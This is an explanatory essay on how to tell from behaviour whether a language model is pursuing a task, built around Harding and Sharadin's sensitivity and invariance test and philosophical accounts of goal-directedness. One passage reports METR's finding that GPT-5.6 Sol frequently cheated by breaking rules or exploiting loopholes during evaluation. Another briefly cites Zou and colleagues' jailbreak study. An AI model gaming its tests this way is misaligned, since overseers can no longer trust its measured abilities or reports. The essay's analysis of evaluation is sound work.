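# Whether Language Models Can Be Said to Pursue a Task, and How to Test This by Behaviour

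## Why a right answer does not show what a model was doing

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and scores possible continuations. ChatGPT, Claude and similar products run on such models. People usually describe the models by their tasks, such as adding two numbers, translating a letter, or sorting film reviews into good and bad. Such a description is a claim about what the model was doing when it produced its text, and the text alone may not be enough to confirm it, because different activities can produce the same text. A pupil who writes "57" under a sum may have added the numbers or copied from a neighbour.

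In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) say that a model "tries" to do a task when its doing that task explains the output better than its doing anything else would. A task here is a kind of problem together with a condition for success on each instance. This sense of "tries" is weaker than the one philosophers of action usually have in mind, and it does not require a will. An output that meets the condition for trying is *directed at* the task, or is an *attempt* at it.

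### From text to a sampled answer

Before a language model processes text, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts it into tokens (whole words, pieces of words, punctuation marks) and replaces each one with a number from a fixed list. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Leiden is beautiful in summer", where one kind of tokenizer keeps the common words whole but splits the city's name into "Lei" and "den". The list typically holds 50,000 to 200,000 tokens, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026). How the text is split can affect the model's answers. Barolo notes that until recently, models miscounted the r's in "strawberry", which they receive in chunks rather than as individual letters.

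From the tokens so far, the model computes one score for every token on the list. A formula, the softmax, turns these scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of token i, and T is the "temperature", which controls how far the probabilities spread out. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) uses a toy customer-service model with four possible next tokens: look up the order, escalate the case, ask for clarification, and deny the request. At T = 1, their scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0 become probabilities of 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. Lowering T to 0.5 raises the probability of the leading option to 0.869, while raising T to 2 lowers it to 0.453 and spreads the difference over the others.

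Another program, the decoder, then picks one token. Under "greedy" decoding it takes the most probable token. Under sampling it makes a pseudo-random draw, so the toy model at T = 1 would do something other than look up the order in more than a third of runs. The decoder adds the chosen token to the text, the model scores the whole list again, and this repeats until the answer ends. Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so one early draw can change the rest of the answer.

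The same request can therefore get different answers at different times. Greedy decoding does not fully prevent this, because commercial servers process many users' requests together in batches. Hydari and Iqbal explain that the make-up of a batch can shift the scores slightly through rounding, enough to reverse the ranking of two nearly tied tokens.

Whether a model is adding, copying or guessing, it runs the same loop of computing scores, turning them into probabilities and choosing a token. Any difference lies in how the network computes the scores, which a user does not see. Written reasoning before the answer does not show which of these the model was doing, because the same loop produces the reasoning token by token. A line such as "first add the tens" is also output that needs explaining.

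### The query and what surrounds it

A tester has to distinguish a query from the input that contains it. For the task of adding two-digit numbers, Harding and Sharadin take the *query* to be a pair of numbers, such as 23 and 34, and the success condition to be that the output matches their sum. The *input* is the text that contains the query. "What is 23 + 34?" and "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" are different inputs for the same query, and a tester could write indefinitely many more. If the task is to judge whether a film review is positive or negative, the query is the review, and the input might add a question asking which it is.

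Everything else that affects the output is part of the *background conditions*, including the wording around the query, the tokenizer, the temperature and the sampling method. Finished products add more. ChatGPT, as Barolo points out, has a fixed system prompt (a set of standing instructions) and filters that block harmful replies. Systems that carry out long jobs have what van Duijn and colleagues call a harness, a program around the model that builds its prompts, processes its answers and calls outside tools. Much of this is invisible to the user.

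What counts as part of the model is partly a matter of choice. Harding and Sharadin identify the model with the bare function from tokens to scores and treat everything around it as background, though they call this choice "largely conventional" and allow that a component that stays fixed in every evaluation could count as part of the model. The choice affects which system a result describes. If a perfect filter stopped every harmful reply, the whole product could not produce one, but the bare model inside it might still be able to.

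### Three routes to 57

Harding and Sharadin describe dialogues in which a user asks a model for 23 + 34 and the model outputs 57. In the simplest, the user only asks for the sum. In another, the user first tells the model to output 57 whatever the question is. In a third, the user first tells the model to output a random number between 50 and 60, and it happens to output 57.

The query and the output are the same in all three cases. Only the wording around the query differs, which by the division above is a difference in background conditions. A grader with an answer key would mark all three outputs correct, but only the reply to the plain question looks like addition. With the added instructions, the model is repeating or picking a number that is also the sum.

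These toy cases are easy because the rival instruction appears in the text. In practice, the text may contain nothing of the sort. Even when the model answers the plain question with 57, it could be repeating a line from its training text.

A model that has just produced the right answer to the sum can, in one sense of "can", produce it. Harding and Sharadin accept this, but deny that evaluators care about that sense. They imagine a model, UNIFORM, that ignores its input and draws every token at random. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, UNIFORM would begin its reply with any given token about once in 50,000 runs. It therefore has some chance of answering 57, and some chance, however tiny, of producing any other text that a real model has produced. It would be odd to credit it with arithmetic on those grounds.

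Repeating a question can expose a lucky guess. A model that picks at random from the eleven whole numbers from 50 to 60, each equally likely, outputs 57 about once in eleven tries, so ten repetitions would almost certainly expose it. The model with the standing instruction to output 57 would be right all ten times, but a longer list of different sums would expose it. These two cases are a reason to require a high score on many queries, such as those in a benchmark (a fixed set of queries with a rule for scoring).

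Harding and Sharadin use the example of a person, Kevin, to argue that a high score is not enough to show what a model was doing. Kevin sorts vases into genuine Ming dynasty pieces and forgeries. Each vase is a query, and he succeeds when his verdict matches what the testers already know. The lighting, the time he gets with each vase and whether he may pick it up are background conditions.

Suppose that Kevin gets nearly every vase right. He may be detecting forgeries, or he may remember the labels from seeing these vases before. He may also be sorting the vases by condition, if the forgeries in this collection happen to be the shabby ones. He could be guessing, but someone who tosses a coin gets ten out of ten vases right only about one time in a thousand. If Kevin went on to get more vases from the same collection right, luck would become even less likely, but we still couldn't tell which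 of the other three explanations was correct. Experiments have found that language models both recall test answers and rely on shortcuts.

Harding and Sharadin add that using a shortcut differs from doing the real task only if the two would give different results in some possible case. If Kevin had memorised every Ming vase, or if his rule of thumb gave the right verdict on all vases, they would accept that he can detect forgeries by that means. An auctioneer who handles only vases that Kevin already knows can also rely on his verdicts.

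Kevin's mistakes are no easier to interpret than his successes. He might be able to tell a Ming vase from a forgery and still misjudge one because the room was dark or something distracted him.

### Attempt and success

Whether an output is an attempt at a task and whether it succeeds are separate questions, and all four combinations occur. For a model that receives the query 23 and 34, they look like this:

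| | Output is 57 | Output is not 57 |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt at addition | The model adds correctly | The model adds, slips in the tens column and outputs 67 |
| No attempt at addition | The model follows an instruction to output 57 whatever the question | The model outputs a refusal to do arithmetic |

An answer key shows whether an output is correct, but not whether the model was attempting the task. A single output of 67, for example, might come from a mistake in adding or from an instruction to name any number below 100. "No attempt" is also always relative to a task. A model that outputs 57 on instruction is not attempting addition, but it is attempting to repeat the number the user requested, and it succeeds.

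The right-hand column needs to be read as carefully as the left. A score that counts only correct answers treats the slip and the refusal alike, although only the slip is evidence about how well the model adds. The same problem arises in research on harmful requests. Harding and Sharadin discuss a 2023 study by Zou and colleagues of prompts that break through a model's safety training. Zou and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the model made a "reasonable attempt" at the request, because models differ in how correct their instructions would be. This measure depended on telling an attempt from a refusal or an evasion, but, as Harding and Sharadin observe, Zou and colleagues did not define "attempt".

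### Who needs the distinction

Because of this distinction, people who measure abilities have to decide which runs to count. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, faced this question in June 2026 when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's "50% time horizon", the length of software task, measured in human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR wrote that the result for GPT-5.6 Sol "depends heavily" on how it detected and treated cheating, and that it had detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had tested with the same harness.

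METR normally counts a run as a failure if the model breaks the rules or exploits a loophole. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that this method put GPT-5.6's time horizon at around 11.3 hours, while counting the same runs as successes put it at over 270 hours. R&D World reports that discarding those runs gave an estimate of 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, and that METR regarded none of the numbers as a robust measurement.

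The results differ because the scoring rules make different assumptions about cheating runs. Scoring a cheating run as a failure treats it as evidence that the model could not have done the task honestly, even though the model may not have tried to. Scoring it as a success assumes that passing the check means completing the task. Discarding the run avoids both assumptions, but it left METR without data for several of its long tasks, which partly explains the very wide interval.

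People who rely on a deployed model have a different worry, which is whether it will keep giving right answers when the inputs change. Recalled answers may work as well as any others for the customer-service tools that Harding and Sharadin mention, which offer users a fixed menu of questions. But if a firm tests a model on reviews of romantic comedies and then uses it on reviews of documentaries, its success in the test may not carry over.

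Someone investigating a failure has to work out what caused the bad output, because different causes call for different repairs. Suppose a customer-service model like the one in Hydari and Iqbal's toy case escalates a dispute it should have resolved. It may have misapplied the refund policy, or it may have followed some other instruction that the harness had placed in its input. Or the decoder may have drawn the less likely token, which happens in one run out of five at the probabilities given earlier.

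A model's score may also fall without the model losing any ability. Harding and Sharadin cite work by Chen and colleagues (2023) in which GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, appeared to get worse at a coding task from one update to the next. The score dropped because of a superficial change in how the model formatted its code, which the scoring rule could not handle.

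## What it could mean for a language model to pursue a task

Before running any test, a tester has to decide what a positive result would show. Suppose a model outputs 57 for 23 + 34, and 58 when the tester changes the 23 to 24. A model repeating a fixed number would not do this, but whether the first model was pursuing addition depends on what pursuit requires. Some philosophers require only a pattern in behaviour, while others also require a certain kind of internal state, such as a desire or an intention, or a certain kind of history. Most of them were thinking of people, animals and simple machines, but their disagreements apply to language models with little change.

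### Reaching the same end from different starting points

In the mid-twentieth century, philosophers of science including Richard Braithwaite and Ernest Nagel tried to explain how a salmon's journey or a tadpole's growth could have a goal, without implying that the future causes the past. In *Goal Attributions in Biology* (2022), Okasha sets out Nagel's answer, which rests mainly on two properties. *Plasticity* means a system can reach its goal by different routes and from many starting points. *Persistence* means it keeps to its course when something disturbs it, because changes inside the system compensate. Nagel's example was how the human body keeps its blood at about 90% water.

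Neither property involves a mind, and Nagel thought this a strength. He argued that an analysis that starts from conscious intention cannot make sense of goals in machines or in organisms that have no intentions. He also rejected the biologist Ernst Mayr's view that a process is goal-directed when an evolved program, chiefly a genetic one, guides it. Nagel noted that people reliably judge which processes have goals without seeing the program, and concluded that they must be judging by behaviour.

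A system built on a language model can show plasticity. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B move one step at a time through mazes drawn in text, towards a goal square. They then rotated or reflected the mazes, or swapped the start with the goal. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference to how well the model did.

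This account is harder to apply to single answers. A model that outputs 57 and stops has no course to return to, unless it writes out its working and corrects a mistake along the way. "The same end" also has to mean something like "the sum of whichever two numbers the query contains" rather than a particular output, since 24 + 34 has a different answer. Different pairs of numbers then serve as the different starting points.

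*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), by the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow, gives a related account that came out of engineering. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the paper to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived. The paper defines behaviour as purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event. A target-seeking torpedo meets this definition, but a clock does not, because its movement has no final condition. A gun does not either, because someone can fire it at random.

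They held that purposeful behaviour generally needs negative feedback, in which the remaining distance from the goal controls what the object does next. Feedback can also go wrong, and they compared a machine that overshoots its target by more and more with a patient whose cerebellum is diseased. When the patient lifts a glass of water, the hand swings more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. The patient is plainly trying to drink, so this account allows for failed attempts.

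The philosopher Richard Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, argued that the proposal covered too much. Rosenblueth and colleagues had defined behaviour as any change of an entity with respect to its surroundings. Taylor pointed out that a static object would then show behaviour whenever the things around it move. The proposal also left "correlation" undefined. In ordinary usage, two things are correlated if they stand in some mutual relationship, and many objects end up in such a relationship with something else.

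Nagel's account has the same difficulty with a marble in a bowl, which comes to rest at the bottom wherever it starts. Nagel added a condition, "orthogonality", to exclude results that follow from simple physical law, but Okasha finds the condition obscure. Okasha also argues that no version of the account has done three things at once: exclude cases like the marble, pick out a single goal for each process, and allow for goals that are never reached.

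The other complaint associated with Taylor is that the goal may not exist. If a goal is a relationship to another object, a system cannot have a goal that involves a missing object. Okasha's example is a salmon making for its home stream after the stream has dried up. Likewise, there is no prime number between 24 and 28, but a language model that is asked for one and checks 25, 26 and 27 for factors does seem to be looking for one.

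Rosenblueth and Wiener replied to Taylor's critique with exasperation in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, writing that he seemed to object to nearly everything in their paper. The most promising reply to the problem of the missing goal is to consider what the system would have done in other circumstances. The salmon would have stopped at the stream if there had been water in it, and the model would have output 29 if the user had asked for a prime between 24 and 30. Okasha grants that hypothetical behaviour may help, but he prefers to abandon a purely behavioural definition and appeal to what is inside the system. Other philosophers have made hypothetical cases central to their accounts.

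### Explaining an output by its end

A *teleological explanation* explains an action by the end to which it is directed, as in "She crossed the room to open the window." The philosopher Scott Sehon holds that such explanations do not have to reduce to causal ones. As Harding and Sharadin summarise his view, an end explains behaviour to the extent that it makes sense of the behaviour in the actual circumstances and in counterfactual ones that differ slightly.

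In the window case, crossing the room makes sense because the window is shut. If it had been open, we would expect the woman to stay in her chair, and if a table had blocked her way, to walk round it. If she would have crossed the room even if the window had been open, the window is probably not why she did it. The explanation can still be right if she fails to open the window because it is painted shut.

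Harding and Sharadin say their approach keeps the spirit of Sehon's proposal. They emphasize that a good explanation should let us predict what would have happened if things had been different. If a model's answer of 57 is directed at adding 23 and 34, we can predict that changing one of the numbers will change the answer and that replacing "+" with "plus" will not. The explanation "it was adding" should also predict the outputs better than a rival such as "it was multiplying". The next section describes the two-part test they build on this idea.

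Sehon was explaining what agents do, but Harding and Sharadin avoid claiming that a model is an agent. They put quotation marks around "action" and call language models "non-agents" for convenience, adding that their framework would still apply if GPT-4 turned out to be an agent. They also point out that people ascribe abilities to things that nobody considers agents. Biologists say that certain enzymes are not able to digest fibrous proteins, and physicists hoped that a detector would be able to find the Higgs boson. By this standard, a pocket calculator's output is directed at addition. That would be awkward for a theory of agency, but not for someone who only wants to know which of a model's outputs to count as attempts.

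One serious objection is that explaining behaviour by its ends may be redundant. In *The Conceivability of Mechanism*, Malcolm considers a theory that would give a complete causal explanation of human movements without mentioning purposes. Its explanation of why a man walked across a room would not depend on whether he meant to open a window. Malcolm noted that nobody had such a theory for human beings, but we have something close to one for language models. The network's weights (the numbers set by training), the input and the decoder's random draw together determine each token, and no step in the calculation is labelled "addition". If the most complete explanation is always the best, then a task is never the best explanation of an output.

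Harding and Sharadin answer that we can assess an explanation in terms of ends without deciding whether it rests on a causal one. "Adding", "repeating a number" and "guessing" are competing descriptions of what the model did. The same calculation underlies all of them, so citing it does not help us choose. The calculation is also hard to use for prediction in practice. Someone with a printout of the weights would have to carry out the whole computation to predict the model's answer to 24 + 34, while someone who knows that the model is adding can predict "58" at once.

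This is a good defence of talking about ends, but it does not show that there is more to having an end than being usefully described as having one. Harding and Sharadin themselves say that their condition is a step towards "a sort of instrumentalism about trying", a position they associate with the philosopher Daniel Dennett.

### The intentional stance

Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a system will do. From the *physical stance*, we predict from its physical make-up. From the *design stance*, we assume that it will work as its designer intended, as most people do with an alarm clock. From the *intentional stance*, we treat it as having beliefs and desires and predict that it will act sensibly given them. People playing against a chess program usually take this stance, assuming that it wants to win and will take an undefended queen.

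*The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition*, a forum post, argues for taking the intentional stance toward language models. It accepts that the design stance is enough for hammers and ordinary software. But it argues that knowing a chatbot consists of trained network layers running on graphics cards hardly helps a user write a better prompt, and that the chatbot's outputs are in practice hard to tell from a person's. This is reasonable for users, but it applies less well to the engineers from the previous section, whose coding score fell because of a formatting change. They needed to know how the scoring rule worked, and attributing desires to the model would not have helped them.

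According to *interpretationism*, attributing beliefs and desires to a system can be true as well as useful. The system has them if attributing them makes the best sense of its behaviour as a whole. It does not need to be conscious or to have a separate internal part for each belief. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, quotes the philosopher David Chalmers as writing that language models plausibly have beliefs and desires if interpretationism is correct. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, notes that if a person produced the same text as a model, we would assume that they wanted to give a cooperative response and believed that the words expressed one. He then asks whether the same is true of the model.

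The words "as a whole" matter most to a tester. A few sums may be enough to show that certain outputs were directed at addition. But to show that a chatbot wants to be helpful, an interpretationist would need a pattern across many kinds of conversation, including those in which being helpful and pleasing the user require different replies.

Against this view, critics can point to behaviour that looks much cleverer than it is. Okasha reports that *Portia* spiders make detours around obstacles to reach their prey. Experiments showed that they follow a simple rule, turning according to whether there are horizontal lines in their field of view. They appear to plan because they seem to study the ground first and then keep going even when the prey is out of sight. Attributing plans to them would be a mistake, and would also distract researchers from the rule. Okasha also cites psychological studies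 suggesting that humans tend from an early age to see purpose where there is none.

An interpretationist can reply that the experiments were also observations of behaviour. "It follows horizontal lines" predicts what the spider does in more situations than "it plans a route", so it is the better interpretation. This is compatible with Okasha's view that there may be no sharp line between real and "as if" intentionality, and that some attributions are still clearly wrong. The reply works if an experiment can distinguish the two descriptions, but if none could, the interpretationist has to say that there is no further fact to find, which many philosophers reject.

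### The model or the character it plays

If a chatbot wants something, it is not obvious what is doing the wanting. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) describes how developers can turn a model into a chatbot by giving it a description of a helpful assistant and some sample dialogue, usually after further training. The model then continues the text as someone who fits the description would. On this view, the chatbot is playing a part, and a user who takes the character's desires at face value can be manipulated.

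Anthropic, which makes Claude, calls its version of this idea the persona selection model. In the first phase of training, a model learns to predict how many kinds of documents continue. The assistant that users talk to is a character whose traits largely determine how the product behaves. If this is right, anyone trying to predict the product's replies should study the character.

If a language model wants something, the want could belong to the network, whose weights are the same in every conversation, to a single running copy of it, to a single conversation (whose successive replies may come from different copies), or to the character. Dung and Thormann (2026), who study explanations of deceptive behaviour as role-play, find that researchers use this vocabulary in different and possibly contradictory ways. They leave open which of these entities has the mental states and refer the reader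 to other philosophers, including Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, who take an interpretationist approach to what a chatbot wants.

A fictionalist might say that nothing real has the wants we attribute to a chatbot. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, treats talk with chatbots as a kind of make-believe. "The assistant wants to help you" would then be like "Hamlet wants revenge", which is true in the play even though Hamlet doesn't exist.

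Role-play still involves a purpose, however, because if a model plays a part, its outputs are directed at playing that part. Suppose a prompt describes a pupil who always forgets to carry, then gives the pupil the sum 27 + 34, and the model outputs 51. The model has succeeded in portraying the pupil, even though the pupil in the story tried to add and got the answer wrong.

A tester can distinguish the task of adding 27 and 34 from the task of portraying a pupil who adds them, without settling who wants what. The tester leaves the numbers alone and describes the pupil as good at arithmetic. If the model was portraying the pupil, its output should change from 51 to 61. The pupil's ability is irrelevant to adding 27 and 34, so this change would make "the model was trying to add and slipped" a poor explanation of the 51. Changing 27 to 28 would not distinguish the tasks, because the output should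 become 52 in either case.

Harding and Sharadin's weak sense of trying has the advantage that a tester can apply it to an output produced under stated conditions without deciding whose wants are involved. But someone who wants to know whether Claude itself has lasting goals, outside any one prompt, has to answer that question.

### A state inside the system

Suppose a woman goes to the kitchen because she is thirsty, because she wants to get away from a tedious phone call, or both. Either reason would make sense of her going, but many philosophers of action hold that her reason is the one that actually caused her to go. In 1963, Donald Davidson argued that we explain an action by citing a belief and a desire that caused it, here perhaps a desire for water and a belief that there is water in the kitchen. Alfred Mele gives the central role to an intention. On such accounts, a model pursues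 addition only if the right sort of internal state produces its answer.

These accounts can easily explain behaviour directed at a goal that doesn't exist, since a salmon can represent its stream whether or not the stream is still there. They also cover people who don't persist. Okasha notes that humans often pursue a goal briefly and then drop it, and we still regard what they did as purposeful. He thinks that if goal-directed processes have anything in common, the most promising candidate is an inner state that represents the goal and helps cause the behaviour. This representation need not be conscious, and a system might use it by comparing it with the present situation and acting to reduce the difference.

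Philosophers disagree about which states are needed and about what has them. Davidson later argued that a creature needs language to have beliefs and desires, which rules out every non-human animal. Okasha reports that this view is unpopular among scientists who study animal behaviour. Language models produce language fluently, but that does not settle whether they have beliefs and desires, because Davidson claimed only that language is necessary.

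The disagreement about language models is just as wide. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that an output needs certain kinds of intention behind it to have a literal meaning, and that language models cannot plausibly have such intentions. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue, partly from research on the insides of networks, that language models meet key conditions of each of several philosophical theories of what makes an internal state represent something.

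These two positions can both be partly right. Goldstein and Levinstein rightly treat dispositions to act as a separate question from representation, since a street map represents a city but has no disposition to act. Similarly, finding the number 57 in a network's internal states before the answer appears would not by itself show that the network intends to output the sum.

Even if pursuit requires an inner state, behaviour can still be evidence of that state. Okasha makes this point against Nagel, who had argued from the fact that we cannot see an organism's program. What makes a process goal-directed is a separate question from how we find out that it is. For example, doctors diagnosed infections from fevers long before anyone had seen a bacterium.

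Experiments on rats show how researchers can infer a goal from behaviour. A rat learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenter then makes the food unattractive to it. If the rat keeps pressing, the psychologist Anthony Dickinson classes the pressing as a habit. He counts an action as goal-directed only if it is sensitive to whether the animal still wants the outcome and to whether the action brings the outcome about. The second requirement means that a rat should be able to learn that the food now depends on a different action. Okasha considers this requirement too strict, since an animal might act on something like a belief and a desire without being able to learn about causes in that way. He doubts that anyone will find fully explicit behavioural criteria, because the link between inner representations and behaviour is too indirect.

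Arghal and colleagues have similar doubts about judging artificial agents by behaviour alone. An agent that keeps failing may have the goal but lack the ability, and an agent with a different goal may behave exactly as its testers hope because doing so is useful to it. They therefore also searched the model's internal activity for traces of the maze and of planned moves, and found a rough map that included the goal's position.

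Researchers who look inside a model still need to study its behaviour. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* discusses a method that classifies an internal state as a belief, a desire or an intention according to its role in the system. The paper argues that the tools for doing this run into trouble in standard cases and, as its title indicates, favours behavioural evidence as the remedy. Part of a state's role is what it leads the system to do, and researchers have to watch the system act to learn that.

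### A history of selection

Ruth Millikan explains a thing's purpose by its history. On her account, a heart is for pumping blood because earlier hearts pumped blood, and this helps explain why hearts exist today. A heart that has stopped still has that purpose but fails to fulfil it.

A language model also has a history of selection. In the first phase of training, an automatic procedure repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the network predicts text better. Later phases favour replies that score well by another standard, such as human raters' approval. On a historical account, one could therefore argue that the model's purpose is to predict text, or to win approval, and that it adds numbers only as a means to this.

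The obvious objection to the historical account is that models with different histories can behave identically. Suppose a faulty disk happened to fill up with exactly the weights of a trained model. The two networks would give the same answers with the same probabilities, but only one would have been trained. It seems strange to say that only that one pursues addition when it gets a sum. A defender of the historical account can accept this result, because the account is meant to explain what a thing is for, and hence what counts as a malfunction, rather than how the thing behaves now.

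Okasha's discussion of water plankton suggests a way to separate the goal of a behaviour from the reason it evolved. The plankton move up and down over the course of a day. The philosopher Larry Wright argued that the goal of this movement is to keep the light around them roughly constant, which an experimenter can check with artificial lamps. Wright thought the movement evolved for the oxygen supply, while Okasha thinks something like avoiding predators is more likely. Experiments with lamps can show what the plankton respond to, but not what advantage the movement gave earlier plankton.

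Likewise, changing a model's input can show that its answers follow the sum of two numbers, but not whether training favoured those answers because they were correct or because they resembled the answers in the training text. To find that out, someone would need to examine the training.

A behavioural test therefore gives a different kind of result depending on the account of pursuit that the tester adopts:

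| Account | What pursuing a task requires | Could behavioural evidence suffice? |
|---|---|---|
| Plasticity and persistence (Nagel; Rosenblueth and colleagues) | The system reaches the same end from many starting points and recovers from disturbance | Yes, though the behaviour may fit more than one goal |
| Teleological explanation (Sehon; Harding and Sharadin) | The task makes sense of the output in actual and nearby counterfactual cases | Often, if the tester can find inputs on which rival tasks would give different outputs; Harding and Sharadin allow that some cases require a look inside the model |
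| Interpretationism (Dennett) | Attributing the goal makes the best sense of the system's behaviour as a whole | Yes, if the evidence covers enough kinds of situation |
| Inner state (Davidson; Mele) | A belief and desire, or an intention, causes the output | No, though behaviour can be evidence that the state exists |
| History (Millikan) | Past selection gave the system, or a part of it, this purpose | No, because systems with different histories can behave identically |

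## The two-part behavioural test

Harding and Sharadin base their test on the idea that an end should make sense of behaviour in nearby cases. The tester changes the input and checks whether the output changes. A *relevant* change alters the query, for example by replacing one of the numbers in a sum. An *irrelevant* change, such as most rewordings of a question, alters the input but not the query.

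According to their Definition 11, being directed at a task explains a model's output if and only if two conditions hold:

- *Sensitivity*: the model produces a different output in response to relevant changes to the input.
- *Invariance*: the model continues to produce the same output in response to irrelevant changes to the input.

In symbols, let M(x) be the output of model M for the input x, and let y be the output that the tester wants to explain. Then y is directed at the task if and only if

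M(x′) ≠ y for each relevant change from x to x′, and

M(x′) = y for each irrelevant change from x to x′.

The word "each" makes this a strict reading, since Harding and Sharadin write of "perturbations" without saying how many the model has to pass. They do exclude changes that would produce inputs the model will never receive in use. Whether a change is relevant also depends on the task. Replacing "+" with "plus" is irrelevant to adding the numbers in a question, but relevant to counting the characters in it.

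### Judging an explanation by its predictions

Harding and Sharadin base both conditions on the idea that one explanation of an output is better than another if it better predicts what the model would do in other circumstances. In this they follow the philosopher James Woodward.

A wrong answer can have a good explanation in this sense. Suppose a model always makes the tens digit one too high, so it outputs 67 for 23 + 34. When the tester changes 23 to 24, the model outputs 68, and when the tester rewords the original question, it outputs 67 again. Both conditions hold, so the 67 counts as an attempt at addition, and the tester can establish this without an answer key.

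In *Perturbed examples reveal invariances shared by language models*, Rawal and Toneva (2023) separate invariance from correctness in a similar way. They imagine two content filters, one for general social media and one for children, that classify the sentence "This game is a killer, totally blew my mind." One filter may label the sentence offensive and the other may not. But if neither label changes when "slayer" replaces "killer", both filters are invariant to that synonym.

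### The addition case, step by step

A model receives "What is 23 + 34?" and outputs 57. To check sensitivity, the tester changes the query from the pair 23 and 34 to the pair 24 and 34. If the model is adding, its output should change to 58. To check invariance, the tester keeps the original query but rewords the prompt as "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" If the model is adding, it should still output 57.

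The tester can make the same two changes in the dialogues where the user first tells the model to output 57 whatever the question is, or to output a random number between 50 and 60. The added instruction stays in place. Models that add, repeat and pick at random would respond like this:

| | Plain question | Told to output 57 | Told to output a random number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original question | 57 | 57 | 57, by chance |
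| 23 becomes 24 | 58 | 57 | Probably another number, such as 52 |
| "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" | 57 | 57 | Probably another number, such as 59 |
| Result for addition | Passes both conditions | Fails sensitivity | Fails invariance |

The last column includes "probably" because a model that picks at random can give 57 again after a rewording. With one change of each kind, such a model would pass both conditions about one time in twelve. Three rewordings would reduce this to less than one in a thousand.

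Harding and Sharadin also show how to confirm what the model was doing when told to output 57. In the instruction, the tester changes 57 to another number, which should change the model's answer, and then changes "output" to "say", which should not. A model that responds this way passes the test for repeating the number the user requested. So the same answer can fail the test for one task and pass it for another.

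### Why a tester needs both conditions

Sensitivity alone is easy to satisfy. UNIFORM, the imaginary model that draws every token at random, almost always produces a different output after a relevant change, because its outputs almost always differ from run to run.

Invariance alone is just as easy to achieve, since a model that ignores its input never changes its answer. Rawal and Toneva point out that some invariances are undesirable, such as an image-captioning model's invariance to word order. Such a model would treat "the dog chased the boy" and "the boy chased the dog" as the same caption, although they describe different pictures.

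An experiment on chatbots that predate large language models shows that invariance can mislead. Niu and Bansal (2018), in *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models*, made "Should-Change" and "Should-Not-Change" edits to the text that dialogue models received. One of the models, DynoNet, played a game in which two bots, each with a private list, talk to find the one entry their lists share. DynoNet looked robust because the edits that had worked on other models had no effect on it. Niu and Bansal then tried cruder edits, such as replacing the bots' words with random ones but keeping the entity names. They concluded that DynoNet was ignoring all the language except those names.

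Another of their models, VHRED, answered technical questions about the Ubuntu operating system. Niu and Bansal scored its replies by how closely their technical verbs matched those in the original human reply. The score was 5.94 on unedited questions and fell to 4.25 when another model paraphrased them. When Niu and Bansal negated the main verb, for example changing "I want some coffee" to "I don't want some coffee", the score was 6.06, not significantly different from the score on unedited questions. Paraphrasing changed the score more than negation did, the reverse of what the two conditions require. This evidence is indirect, because a reply can change without matching the human reply any better or worse.

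Some definitions of a capability require invariance but have no separate sensitivity condition. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) counts a capability as present if a model's average score is significantly above a baseline and is robust to minor changes in the meaning of the query and the prompt. A model that always output 57 would fail this definition on a varied set of sums because its score would be too low. But if the score counts only correct answers, the definition cannot identify a model that is trying to add but getting the sums wrong.

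### Problems with the wording

Suppose the tester changes "What is 23 + 34?" to "What is 24 + 33?" The change is relevant because it replaces one pair of numbers with another, but the right answer is still 57, so a model that adds correctly will give the same output as before. Read literally, the sensitivity condition then implies that the model's original output was not directed at addition. A model that multiplied the numbers would meet the condition, because its output would change from 782 to 792.

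Harding and Sharadin do not discuss this case. The objection comes from applying their definition of a relevant change to their own example. They could reply that "sensitive" describes a general tendency rather than a response to every change, so a model that adds numbers would count as sensitive to them because most changes to the numbers alter its output. But they define sensitivity as producing a different output in response to "these perturbations", with no exception for changes that leave the right answer the same.

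The problem is fairly rare in addition. Of the 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, only 38 add up to 57, so a tester who replaced both numbers at random would get another such pair less than once in 200 tries. The problem is much more common in tasks with few possible answers. If the task is to judge whether a film review is positive or negative, replacing one positive review with another changes the query but not the right answer. A model that classified every review correctly would fail the literal condition on all such changes.

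The sensitivity condition would be too weak even if a change counted as relevant only when it changed the right answer. The change to 24 + 33 would then no longer count against an adding model, but the condition would still require only that the output be different. A model that output 12 after the tester changed 23 to 24 would meet it.

Sampling can change a model's answer even when the tester has changed nothing, so a model can fail the invariance condition while pursuing the task. Suppose a model usually adds correctly but once outputs 67 by mistake. When the tester rewords the question, the model outputs the correct answer, 57. Read literally, the condition implies that the 67 was not an attempt at addition, although the model was adding both times. The definition can therefore handle a mistake the model makes every time better than one it makes occasionally.

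A tester could use greedy decoding instead. This removes most of the variation, but the result then applies only to the model under greedy decoding, and many products use another method. Fixing the random seed (the number that determines the sequence of pseudo-random draws) doesn't solve the problem either, because a rewording changes the token probabilities, and the same draw can then select a different token.

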